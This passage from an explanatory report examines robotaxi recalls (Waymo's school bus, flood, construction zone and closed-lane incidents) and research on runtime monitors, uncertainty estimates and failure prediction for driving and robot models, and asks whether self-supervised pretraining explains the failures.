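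The feature had caused no such trouble before the new prediction method, so testing the feature alone would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. When the company filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

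The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who complained that five of them came after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November offering reassurance about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the update, since some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Two incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 are stronger evidence, because they happened about two months after the last car was updated. The NTSB is investigating both and has not yet determined a probable cause.

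On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

That sounds damning, but the two periods are very different in length. Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely for about nine weeks before it finished the fix, and about 50 weeks then passed before the query. If r is the number of incidents per week before the fix and r′ the number after it, most incidents will fall in the later period whenever

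$$50\,r' > 9\,r, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{r'}{r} > 0.18$$

Even if a fix prevented 80% of incidents, most incidents would still fall in the later period. School holidays, a growing fleet and closer public attention would also affect the count, so the query needs rates per encounter with a stopped bus. The count shows that the problem continued, but not whether the old fault remained or the later cars passed buses for another reason.

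### Construction zones and a flooded road

Waymo began to offer freeway rides in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more cars made the same kind of mistake on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars detect and respond to closures.

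On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way, this time by driving between the cones that marked the next lane as closed. Together with the earlier group of incidents, that made 13 entries. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

Waymo's remedy included new software that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. The first version of Waymo's report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in outline. According to the amended version of 2 July, the update started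 on 16 June, freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and the last car had the update by 29 June.

Another recall that spring concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This is the clearest case in the filings of a system that detected a hazard but responded wrongly. TransFuser++ failed similarly on a blocked road in the Fail2Drive tests.

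Waymo had no software fix for floods when it filed that recall in May. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This narrowed the operational design domain, an approach that can work without improving the driving model, but only if someone can predict where the hazard will be. Waymo can check a weather forecast or a list of planned roadworks, but it can't look up where a police officer will stop traffic after a crash.

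### Closed lanes again in November

The June remedy did not end the freeway problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The 11 entries cited in many news reports are these eight plus these three, and exclude the 13 from the spring.

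The wording suggests that the 6 November update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than help them recognise closures. If so, the three later entries show that avoidance failed, but they are not evidence of how well a new recognition method would work.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November. It called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to bypass a traffic break, in which a police car holds back the vehicles behind it. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The ban will last until Waymo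 satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

The state's order applied only to California, but on 17 November Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the US. It had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. The second followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the general fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An officer's order to stop still applies when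 a van passes between the officer and the car, so the system has to retain the instruction while its cameras can't see the officer.

The November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave the number as 3,871, which is the June figure.

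| Recall filed | Situation | Vehicles | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software, now under federal review |
| 6 May 2026 | Flooded fast road | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development at filing |
| 17 June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | New software, advance notice of closures, more remote help |
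| 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | No final remedy by 30 November; cars stay off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | New software, complete by 6 November |

### What the filings give as the cause

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty on NHTSA's form in the school bus, flood and construction-zone reports, so readers have to look for Waymo's explanations in the defect descriptions and timelines.

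The school bus report is the most specific, describing a changed prediction method and a feature for clearing the road. Waymo writes that the cars in the construction zones gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first fault calls for better priorities and the second for better perception. The flood report shows that the car detected the water but does not explain why it kept going. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]" about the November closures and credits it to the DMV, but the link leads to Waymo's federal filing.

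None of the three full reports mentions a foundation model, pretraining or training data. Waymo's foundation model may have contributed to the school bus fault, because it predicts the behaviour of other road users and a change to prediction set off the fault. But the report does not identify the method that Waymo changed, and the rule about clearing the road may have mattered more. These events are therefore not evidence that self-supervised training caused the failures.

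Waymo could probably settle the question for its own cars. Its engineers could replay the sensor recordings from a closed lane and check whether the system had marked the lane as closed before choosing a path. If it had, the fault is in how the system chooses an action. If not, they could add the missing cones or signs to the system's internal representation of the scene and see whether the path changed. Outsiders can't run these tests because they have no access to the recordings or the model.

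According to the filings, Waymo changed its procedures after incidents involving ramp signs in Phoenix, then had trouble with cones in the Bay Area. It changed its software after the cone incidents, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Human drivers understand a ramp sign, a row of cones and a police car moving slowly across the lanes as much the same instruction to keep out. A driving system may need to learn each of them separately, much as some models in the simulated roadworks relied on the sign and others on the cones. If a developer fixes a failure and the system then passes a replay of it, that shows only that the system can now handle that version of the problem.

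A new test also has to distinguish the effect of a new software version from that of knowing the location. If Waymo adds a closure to its maps, its cars will avoid it even if they recognise cones no better than before. A more convincing test would give the cars no advance notice of the closure and vary the cone spacing, lighting, traffic and approach lane. Waymo may run such tests, but the recall reports contain no results from them.

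### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. When it filed the school bus recall, it said its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By June 2026 it claimed a reduction of about 92% (13-fold) over more than 170 million miles. Rivers cites the latest figure, from September, of 95% fewer serious crashes.

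In 2025, Waymo's researchers published their method and results from 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They compared Waymo's crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, which they calculated from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% lower.

The choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the comparison is open to reasonable objections. Waymo calculates the figures itself. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and many old cars, so the gap between Waymo and an alert driver in a new car must be smaller. Many minor crashes also go unreported, so researchers have to estimate the true human rate, though this matters less for serious injuries. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison,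 since American drivers average a little over one per 100 million miles.

The most relevant objection here is that the 2025 comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to judge how a car behaves at a closed lane on Route 101. The streets where the cars drive may also change. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo tells another California regulator that the DMV approved a larger operational design domain on 21 November 2025. Miles driven in the old domain are only indirect evidence of how the cars will perform in the new one.

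Even a record that included freeways could look excellent while the cars handled closures badly. Set the human crash rate at 1, and suppose that a robotaxi has a rate a in ordinary driving and b in some rare kind of scene that makes up a share p of its miles. Its overall rate is

$$R = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi is 95% less dangerous than a human driver in ordinary scenes (a = 0.05), but ten times as dangerous in a rare scene that makes up one mile in 1,000. Its overall danger relative to a human driver is then R = 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.06, so the overall reduction falls only from 95% to 94%. A company could publish that figure in good faith while road workers faced ten times the usual danger. Nobody has published the real rate for Waymo's cars at closures.

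The closed-lane entries would not affect the crash figures in any case, because Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from them. The same is true of the school bus violations in the December recall. Crash figures don't include violations that cause no crash, and a car can pass stopped school buses illegally many times before a child steps out in front of it. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on that recall, but the report doesn't give the comparison.

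Robotaxis are also more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a closure that one car fails to recognise is likely to cause trouble for the next, whereas a second human driver may well see it. This probably explains why three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame, and why five cars in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area went wrong on a single day. The 11 autumn incidents therefore provide less evidence about how often the system fails at closures than 11 independent incidents would. They are also a reason to stop the whole fleet after the first few, because waiting for more would expose more workers to a known fault.

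California's order fits the safety record because it lets robotaxis keep driving on city streets, where their crash figures are good, but bars them from the roads where they keep failing.

### Tesla in glare and fog

NHTSA also opened an investigation into the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA set out to determine whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond properly.

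Fog changes how a familiar road looks, whereas a closed lane or a police officer's signal calls for a different action. Tesla's system relies mainly on cameras and on a human driver who must be ready to take over, so it must detect a worsening view early enough for the driver to react. Waymo's cars have no human driver, but they do have LiDAR and radar, which can still measure distances when glare blinds a camera. The extra sensors were not enough at the flooded road, where the car had already detected the water.

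## Can the system tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

A car that drives badly in fog can still avoid a crash if it detects the fog in time to slow down or ask for help. A runtime monitor is a component that runs alongside the main model and raises an alarm when it detects inputs or behaviour that the model may not handle. What the vehicle should do after an alarm is a separate design problem.

One way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to compare each camera image with the driving system's training images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether pretrained image encoders are good enough for this.

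### Scoring how unusual an image is

Their monitor works in four steps:

1. Run the driving system's training images through a frozen pretrained encoder and store the features.
2. Fit a density model, which estimates how common each combination of features is among those images.
3. Encode each new camera image and calculate its density.
4. Raise an alarm if the density is below a threshold.

The monitor works without access to the driving model, so a carmaker could add it to a system bought from a supplier. It requires a few examples of unfamiliar images, but only to set the threshold.

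Keser and colleagues compared five ways to score an image. The simplest averages its similarity to all the training images. The best was usually a normalising flow, a network g that reshapes the features of the training images until they follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. The density of a bell curve is easy to calculate, and because g is invertible, it also gives the density of the original features f:

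$$\log p(f) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(f);\,0, I) + \log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. Suppose there were only one feature, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training images. Then g(f) = (f − 10)/2, and the correction is log ½. An image with the value 10 has a log density of about −1.6, and one with the value 18 has about −9.6. A threshold of −6 would flag only the second image.

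The familiar images were mostly from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German cities. For the tests on real bad weather, the familiar images were clear-weather scenes from ACDC, which also includes images of the same places in fog, rain and snow and at night. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm, then counted how many unfamiliar images raised no alarm.

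The best encoder came from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that the monitor missed when it combined a normalising flow with a strong version of each of three encoders.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real objects lying on the road | 16 | 37 | 46 |
| Objects added by an image generator | 2 | 43 | 69 |
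| Light synthetic fog | 36 | 67 | 83 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0 | 21 | 54 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5 | 47 | 80 |
| Synthetic rain | 0 | 4 | 35 |
| Real fog | 8 | 4 | 46 |
| Real night | 2 | 23 | 31 |
| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 58 |
| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 28 |

The monitor missed more of the real rain images than the synthetic ones, probably because the synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, whereas many of the real images show little more than a wet road. The density model mattered as much as the encoder. With average similarity instead of a flow, the Grounding DINO monitor missed 47% of the real objects and 83% of the generated ones.

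These are the best results from 19 encoders and five scoring methods, so they may slightly overstate performance. In the tests with new objects, a monitor could also be responding to something other than the object. The photographs of real objects come from a different set of drives, and an image generator can leave traces around whatever it adds. Photographing the same street with and without the object would show whether the monitor detects the object itself.

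### What a 5% false alarm rate means in traffic

Grounding DINO's encoder processed about 16 full-size images per second on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 2,880 false alarms per hour. Many would come in bursts because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it makes more sense to count falsely flagged scenes than individual frames.

In this invented example, a car passes through 360 ten-second scenes per hour, one of them unfamiliar, and the monitor judges each scene once. If α is the false alarm rate and β the miss rate, the car makes 359α needless stops per hour and the monitor misses 100β unfamiliar scenes in 100 hours. In the table, only the pairing of 5% with 16% comes from Keser and colleagues' test with real objects. The other rates are made up.

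| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Needless stops per hour | Unfamiliar scenes missed in 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 18 | 16 |
| 1% | 35% | 3.6 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.4 | 60 |

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. At the monitor's loosest setting, the car stops needlessly about every three minutes, and only about one alarm in 22 is real. At the strictest setting, the car stops needlessly only once in nearly three hours, but the monitor misses most unfamiliar scenes.

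Requiring several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With a 5% false-alarm rate, three independent false alarms in a row would occur at a rate of 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But an odd shopfront that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. The system also has more time to wait for extra frames in fog, which lasts for minutes, than when there is a mattress 40 metres ahead.

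### Changes that the encoder ignores

If an encoder gives two images the same features, every density model on those features gives them the same score, so no threshold can separate them. For example, if a contrastive encoder has discarded information about the fish in a photograph, a detector that relies on its features can't flag an unusual fish.

DINOv2 comes close to this with light fog. Its two best versions missed between 83% and 92% of the foggy images, depending on the density model, while a monitor that gave random scores would have missed 95%. One possible reason is that DINOv2's training makes it less sensitive to altered colours and blur, and light fog dulls colours and softens detail. Keser and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the training that helps an encoder recognise a car in fog also makes the fog harder to detect from the encoder's output.

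The monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm for light fog if the driving model can cope with it. The danger arises when a change affects the driving model but not the monitor's encoder. Using one encoder for both jobs creates a different danger, because if its features omit an obstacle, the driving model won't plan around it and the monitor won't raise an alarm.

Grounding DINO, the best encoder here, was trained on images in which people had marked and named objects, not by self-supervision. That training may have taught it to represent small objects on the road. Labels alone don't explain its success, since an encoder with the same basic architecture, trained on ImageNet's labels, missed 44% of the real objects.

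The main model may also label an unfamiliar image correctly. The Grounding DINO monitor flagged every image from a set of Indian street scenes, so a car with this threshold could not have driven there. Keser and colleagues checked whether the monitor's scores predicted errors, using networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The usual measure for this task, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the classes. One network's mIoU was 43.6% on all the Indian scenes and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor scored as most familiar. The scores therefore carry some information about errors, but a gain of about six points is small when it requires rejecting three quarters of the images.

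### Uncertainty in the model's own answers

Another way to find likely errors is to use the main model's own confidence. A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability p for every class c, and the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and about 2.9 when 19 classes share it equally.

Detecting an unfamiliar scene is difficult because a network can be confidently wrong. Eren Aydemir, who works on autonomous trucks at Ford Otosan, raised this problem at a University of Southern California workshop in October 2025. According to USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), he described deep learning models as "overconfident, even when they're wrong", especially in poor light, in fog or when something blocks the view. Keser and colleagues' results agree with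 this, as an alarm based on the entropy of a conventional segmentation network missed 88% of the images with real objects and 90% of those with dense fog.

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether better uncertainty estimates would help a foundation model. They fine-tuned a network on Cityscapes, starting from the encoder of SAM2, a general segmentation model whose encoder developers had first pretrained by masked autoencoding. Its mIoU was 76.6% in clear weather, 54.0% in synthetic fog and 46.7% in synthetic rain. They then tried four methods:

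- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network ten times with a random part of it switched off and measures how much the answers vary.
- A deep sub-ensemble compares the answers of ten decoders that share one encoder.
- Test-time augmentation compares the answers for flipped and rescaled copies of the image.
- Evidential deep learning trains the network to output the amount of evidence for each class, and treats little evidence as high uncertainty.

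The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network labels some pixels with 90% confidence and 80% of those labels are correct, the gap for those pixels is 10 points.

| Method | Clear (points) | Rain (points) | Fog (points) | Time per image (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 59 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 656 |
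| Deep sub-ensemble | 0.7 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 315 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 203 |
| Evidential deep learning | 5.0 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 73 |

No method was reliably better than the plain network. Test-time augmentation had the smallest error in rain and the second largest in fog, so a developer who tested only in rain would have picked the wrong method for fog. Delay also matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres while Monte Carlo dropout processes one image.

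Even the small errors in the table are only mildly reassuring, because they are averaged over all pixels, and most pixels in a street scene show things like road, buildings and sky. A network could be badly overconfident about pedestrians without much effect on the average.

The sub-ensemble was better at locating errors. In fog, 89% of the wrongly labelled pixels had uncertainty above the median for their image, compared with 80% for the plain network. But this test flags half the pixels of every image, however clear or foggy, so it can show where the errors probably are but can't show whether the car should stop.

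Aydemir's team found Monte Carlo dropout promising, but Landgraf and colleagues, who used it for a different purpose, found that it often did worse than adding nothing. Aydemir's team used it to pick out difficult images for further training, which improved accuracy by 3%. Speed hardly matters in that task, and a badly chosen image does little harm.

### Ordinary scenes that need a new action

Neither kind of monitor is likely to raise an alarm when ordinary lorries block a road, because the image resembles thousands of training images and the network may label every pixel correctly and confidently. A monitor can catch a driving model that fails to stop there only by checking what the system is doing or is about to do.

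Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) made progress on such monitors for robot arms with *SAFE*. They point out that a general-purpose robot will often face tasks it has not trained on, so treating every unfamiliar task as a failure makes little sense. They trained a small network to predict failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model, using successful and failed attempts at several tasks, each labelled only by its outcome. The network updates a failure score as the arm moves.

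They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. In a simplified example, they would calculate the average score at each moment across 99 successful attempts. They would then record the furthest each attempt's score rises above this average, and set the margin at the 90th smallest of these values. A new successful attempt of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the margin and causing a false alarm.

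The guarantee on false alarms holds only for situations of the same kind as those used to set the threshold, so it is weakest in the new situations for which people want a monitor. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

The SAFE researchers measured how well the scores separate failures from successes using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. On new simulated tasks, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. Two leading out-of-distribution detectors, adapted to use the same features, averaged 66% and 71%, which suggests that learning from failures helps. On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks. The researchers suspect this is because the real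 tasks were more varied and failed in less similar ways.

In the simulated tests, scores were compared at the same elapsed time for all attempts at a task. The LIBERO simulator stops an attempt when it succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so an attempt's duration alone would otherwise have revealed whether it failed.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught, averaged over nine alarm settings. For the model π0 on a real robot arm, SAFE scored 0.41. A monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. Such a monitor would be useless, so F1 is a poor measure here, but SAFE's low score still means it missed many failures or raised many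 false alarms.

The score rose to 0.54 when the monitor's training and calibration data also included attempts with similar changes. For another model, π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may still fail under changes that these attempts don't cover. The monitor therefore has the same weakness as the robot, and developers have to anticipate which new conditions the robot will face.

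### Warnings that come in time

A warning is of little use once the robot can no longer recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured how often warnings came early enough. They ran the model OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks and trained simple classifiers to predict failure from its internal features. To estimate its chance of recovery, they restored saved moments from failed attempts and let the model try again from each one. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which that estimate stays at 10% or less.

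The table shows the trade-off on 95 attempts that they had kept out of training. An attempt lasts at most 520 steps.

| Alarm when predicted chance of failure reaches | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Typical warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

No setting of the monitor is good enough for unsupervised work, because to catch most failures in time it has to interrupt almost two thirds of the attempts that would have succeeded. A person might still rescue an attempt after the point of no return, since that point depends on what OpenVLA itself can do.

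Some of the monitor's success may also come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded 80% of the time when putting a book in a caddy but 12% of the time when putting two moka pots on a stove. A classifier that identified the moka pots could predict failure before the arm had done anything wrong. The held-out attempts used the same ten tasks, so testing on them can't rule this out.

However, the features seem to contain information about more than the task. One of them was strongly active when the arm stalled near an object it was supposed to move. Of the 30 attempts in which this feature was most active, 29 failed, and those failures came from four different tasks. A developer could use such a feature to raise an alarm and to identify what kind of failure is coming.

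### Vision-language models as judges

A monitor that uses a robot model's internal features has to be retrained for each new model. A vision-language model can instead judge any robot's attempt from a video and the instruction, and developers already use such judges to decide whether a robot should try again. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources.

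The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to label the attempt a success. Mistaking a failure for a success is the more dangerous error if the robot then moves on to the next step. Newer models may do better.

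The judges' accuracy depended mainly on what they had to see. They did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole, no judge exceeded 60% accuracy. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini choose the relevant part of the picture and then judge an enlarged crop of it, which raised its average accuracy from 77% to 80%.

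These judges work on finished attempts, so their scores don't show how well they would warn of a failure in progress. They also used only images and text, although four of the 14 sources include recordings of force or sound, which might reveal whether a peg has gone in when the camera can't.

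## What the cases share, and how much self-supervised training explains

A monitor can flag an unfamiliar scene, but it can't show why the main model fails there. The table compares the seven cases by what changed, how much worse the system performed and where in training the fault seems to have arisen.

| Case | What changed | Fall in performance | Stage the evidence points to | Did broader data help? |
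| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image encoders | A logo on every truck photograph | CLIP's accuracy: 85.0% to 80.5% | Caption pretraining, plus a quirk of the labelled photographs | Not by size alone |
| Taxi routes | One turn in 100 forced | Valid routes: 99% to 69% | Next-turn training on shortest routes only | Yes: with random walks, 99% stayed valid |
| Planner moved to a new city | Boston to Singapore | Error: 0.60 m to 5.86 m | Unclear; the whole planner matters | Yes, but the added data included Singapore |
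| Simulated driving | New obstacles, animals and blocked roads | Success rate: down 22.8% on average | Mostly imitation learning | Yes: examples of escaping trouble raised success from 55% to 63% |
| Robot arm | Objects swapped on a table | π0.5's success: 96% to 27% | Fine-tuning by imitation | Only when the new demonstrations rearranged the objects |
| Household robot | 30 unfamiliar homes | Success of 56%; no figure for familiar homes | Unknown | Yes: 8% without videos of people, 56% with them |
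| Robotaxis | Closed freeway lanes | 24 known entries; no failure rate | Unknown outside the company | Unknown |

In each case with a known cause, the model had learned a cue, route or motion that worked well enough on its training data but not elsewhere. Self-supervised pretraining stands out as a possible cause only for the image encoders, and only if caption training counts as self-supervised. In the cases with blocked roads and rearranged tables, the fault arose mainly when the models learned to act. Experiments that change one part of training at a time give better evidence, because these cases were not designed to separate the possible causes.

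### Encoders trained with and without labels

To judge a pretraining objective fairly, researchers must keep the training images the same and change only what the encoder learns to predict. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders that had all trained on ImageNet's photographs, some with labels and some with one of four self-supervised methods. The researchers ran the encoders on 26 datasets, clustered the features with standard algorithms, and scored how well the clusters matched human labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is a perfect match.

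The table shows the difference in points between the self-supervised and supervised encoders' scores, and how much the self-supervised encoders' scores changed after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels. It leaves out MAE, which groups whole images poorly until it is fine-tuned.

| Test images | Self-supervised minus supervised | Change after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much like ImageNet | −9.8 | +11.1 |
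| ImageNet's categories as art, as sketches or on new backgrounds | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| New categories in similar photographs | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Fine distinctions, such as bird species | No significant difference | No significant change |
| Far from ImageNet, such as tissue samples and satellite images | +4.1 | −5.8 |

Training with labels helped when the new task resembled the old one, but hurt when the new task was very different. The scoring somewhat favours encoders trained with labels. For example, self-supervised encoders tended to group photographs of house numbers by colour and font. That is a reasonable way to sort them, but it counts as an error when the labels are digits.

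One of Lowe and colleagues' tests is closer to a street hazard such as a deer on a motorway, where a familiar object appears on the wrong background. They pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from other photographs. When the background came from a random photograph instead of one of the same class, the supervised encoder's score fell by 11 points, and the scores of three self-supervised encoders with the same architecture fell by 12 to 18. DINO, a self-supervised encoder, lost 11 points with a transformer architecture, while its supervised counterpart lost 15. On such images, the choice of self-supervised method seems to matter as much as whether the encoder was trained with labels.

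*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. In its most extreme test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. During training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a plane. The researchers then froze each encoder, paired digits and photographs at random, and trained a new linear classifier on some of these images to tell cars from planes. It was right 86.1% of the time with self-supervised features and 51.5% with supervised ones, where guessing would give 50%. The supervised encoder could predict every training label from the digit, so it didn't need to learn anything about cars and planes, whereas a self-supervised encoder has to describe the image more fully.

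But that advantage appeared only because the new classifier learned from randomly paired images. With a classifier trained on the original pairs, the self-supervised encoders' accuracy works out at about 51%, no better than the supervised encoder's. The self-supervised encoders had kept the information about the photograph, but the classifier still relied on the digit. A car or robot normally learns its actions from similarly biased data, so a better encoder may not help it much.

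Comparisons of newer encoders favour self-supervision but are harder to interpret. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), which covers a contest to label outdoor scenes, reports a score of 74.68% for a DINOv3 encoder and 66.05% for a supervised encoder more than three times its size. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found that video encoders in the V-JEPA family behaved alike and differed from other self-supervised encoders on all five kinds of test. V-JEPA 2 and a rival, VideoPrism, differed sharply in robustness although both were trained on large, varied collections of video. This suggests that the training objective matters, but the collections were not the same, so the data could also explain the difference.

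Self-supervision can make an encoder better or worse in a new scene, depending on the method and how new the scene is, so it does not by itself explain failures.

### Accuracy rises slowly with the number of examples

The models may also fail on things that were rare or absent in their training data. To test this, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets and counted how many images in large captioned collections showed each one. An image counted only if its caption contained the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

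Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. If n₀ images of a concept give an accuracy of A₀, then n images give about

$$A(n) = A_0 + b\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{n_0}$$

where b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. As an invented example, suppose that a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after training on 1,000 images of it, and that b is 10.

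| Training images of the concept | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |
| 10,000,000 | 80% |

The first 10 points require 9,000 more images, and the last 10 require 9 million. Doubling the whole dataset doubles the count for every concept and adds only about 3 points (10 × log₁₀ 2). The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

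Rare concepts might be inherently harder to recognize. Many of the rarest are animals such as wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds, which most people would struggle to name too. Udandarao and colleagues checked two other explanations. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, although accuracy fell substantially. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. Neither check controls for difficulty, so difficulty may still explain part of the trend.

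Web collections tend to have the same gaps, which is the more worrying result for safety. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection, and the counts in different collections were strongly correlated (between 0.63 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Adding a second web crawl therefore mostly adds more examples of concepts that were already common. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet.

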